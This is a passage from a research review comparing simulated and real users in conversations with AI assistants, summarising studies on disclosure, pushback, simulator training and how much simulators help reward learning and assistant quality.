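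Most of these results concern task success. The assistant had to carry out goals assigned to the customers, but did not have to learn what they would want next time. How much users disclose also affects reward inference. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-5.4 scored users' messages from 1 to 10 for how much they repeated the user's written profile, and simulated users averaged 3.6 while people averaged 1.4. A learner tested with simulated users like these may only have to record preferences that a real user would not have stated.

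*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a related difference between 146 people and simulated users planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. Except when choosing gifts, the people more often worked through a plan step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once. The two groups had partly different tasks and assistants, which may account for some of the difference. Still, step-by-step requests give a learner more turns to learn from but less information in each.

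Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person does not always work. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended, but it also expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### What an objection reveals

Several reward learners treat a complaint as evidence that the assistant did something the user dislikes, which requires complaints to depend on what the assistant did. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested for this dependence using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a language model labelled each message as pushback or not.

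Suppose a learner sees an objection and wants to know whether the assistant had disagreed with the user's position. If disagreement and agreement start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the last column:

| User | Objects after disagreement | Objects after agreement | Chance that the assistant had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 50% |
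| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 66% |

An objection from GPT-6 Luna, Huang's main simulator, is no evidence of the assistant's stance. Huang measures sensitivity by the difference between the two objection rates, and by that measure Sonnet and Opus are close to real users. But Sonnet and Opus object so often in both cases that an objection from either is weaker evidence of the stance than one from a real user. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations, for which the real users' figure would be 69%.

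Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a claim that a language model judged false, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. In one case the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. If a simulated traveller behaves this way, its complaints will mainly reflect errors in the flight information, and a learner will infer very little from them about what the traveller likes.

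Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate of objections closer to theirs, but it still objected about equally after agreement and disagreement. Luna often responded to disagreement by restating its request ("I meant ..."). If half of these replies were really objections, the gap between Luna and real users would shrink from 12 points to about 5.

The labels are a weakness of the study. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators, classified which messages were objections, and with one of two alternative judges there was almost no gap between Luna and real users. The positions were also mostly claims and opinions rather than preferences among options, so the results are evidence about how to model a user's feedback, but only indirect evidence about how accurately a learner would recover rewards.

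### Training the same assistant with different simulators

A simulator may be unrealistic in many ways without harming the assistant trained with it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulator. All the main simulators started from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024. The simplest was a role-player given the user's goal and told to act like a person. A better role-player also received a real opening message and a personality, such as impatience. For a third simulator, the researchers fine-tuned the model on users' messages from WildChat.

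Language models that could see the user's goal scored each conversation, and the assistant learned to raise the score. The researchers then tested each assistant on a checklist for real WildChat requests and in new conversations with several simulators:

| Assistant trained with | Checklist items satisfied | Score with the simple role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Score with a second fine-tuned simulator |
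|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Better role-player | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested only with the simple role-player. They differ when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, including one built from later conversations that no assistant had trained with. An elicitation system tested only with its developers' own simulator could likewise have a weakness that the simulator does not reveal. A larger role-player did not help significantly, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the checklist score from 60.7% to 64.8%.

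In the user study, 283 people chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked through at least five turns with two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the simple role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so that training brought no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the simple role-player. The researchers did not test the better role-player with people, so the human evidence against role-playing covers only its simplest form.

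This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator can affect how much people like an assistant, but not evidence about reward inference, because the assistants learned to handle users in general and never had to estimate one person's preferences. The gains were largest in creative writing and role play, where the user's wishes matter most, and negligible in mathematics and programming.

### Simulators trained on real people's messages

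Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator learns to reproduce what users actually wrote. But a person could have written many other things in the same situation, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward messages that could pass for the user's own. Their simulator, built on Qwen3-8B from 2025, reads some of a person's earlier messages and a summary of their personality, then writes the next message. A larger language model compares it with the real message and gives a score s from 1, if the real one is clearly the human's, to 7, if the simulated one seems to be. The reward is

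(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes the incentive to write messages that seem more human than a real person's.

The researchers then showed 360 people a user's history and two possible next messages, and asked which one the user had written. The table shows how often participants picked the simulated message, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
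|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

A score of 57% means that people mistook the simulated message for the real one more often than they identified the real one correctly. They were probably looking for what a typical user would write, and real users are sometimes atypical. In a published example, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while every model continued with the previous topic.

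A simulator can pass as a user without sharing that user's preferences. In chatbot conversations, one version of the simulator scored only about 5%, on a scale from 0% to 100%, for making the same points as the real message. "The JetBlue flight, please" sounds equally natural from someone who likes the airline and someone who hates stops, so a simulator could give another traveller's reasons for every choice and still pass as a user. The human evidence therefore supports the simulator's realism in conversation but not its use for checking inferred rewards.

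Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, come closer to modelling the reward. Before writing each message, their simulator produces a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user would criticise that answer. WildChat contains no such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them by reading each conversation and guessing what the user had thought. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models (2025) to produce both the assessments and the messages.

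The simulator's ratings were tested against real ones from 909 conversations in which people worked on documents or mathematics with an assistant and then rated it. The table shows the correlation between people's ratings and the simulator's average rating.

| Size of Gemma 3 | Prompted to play the user | Trained with private assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
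| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The advantage shrank as the models grew and was not significant for the largest model, whose prompted version did slightly better on mathematics. These are people's own ratings, so the result is more relevant to reward learning than a Turing test is. But the simulator was given only the conversation, so it was predicting how satisfied a typical user would be. A high correlation would not show that it could distinguish between two people who want different things from the same answer.

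Naous and colleagues also used the private ratings as the reward for training a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its checklist score rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Having a separate language model judge the same simulator's conversations gave 41.1% and took more than twice the computation. Ratings from an untrained Gemma simulator gave 40.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new method of training the simulator. No people tried these assistants. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the checklists and had also written the assessments that the simulator learned from, so the trained simulator's small advantage over the untrained one may partly reflect Gemini's own standards.
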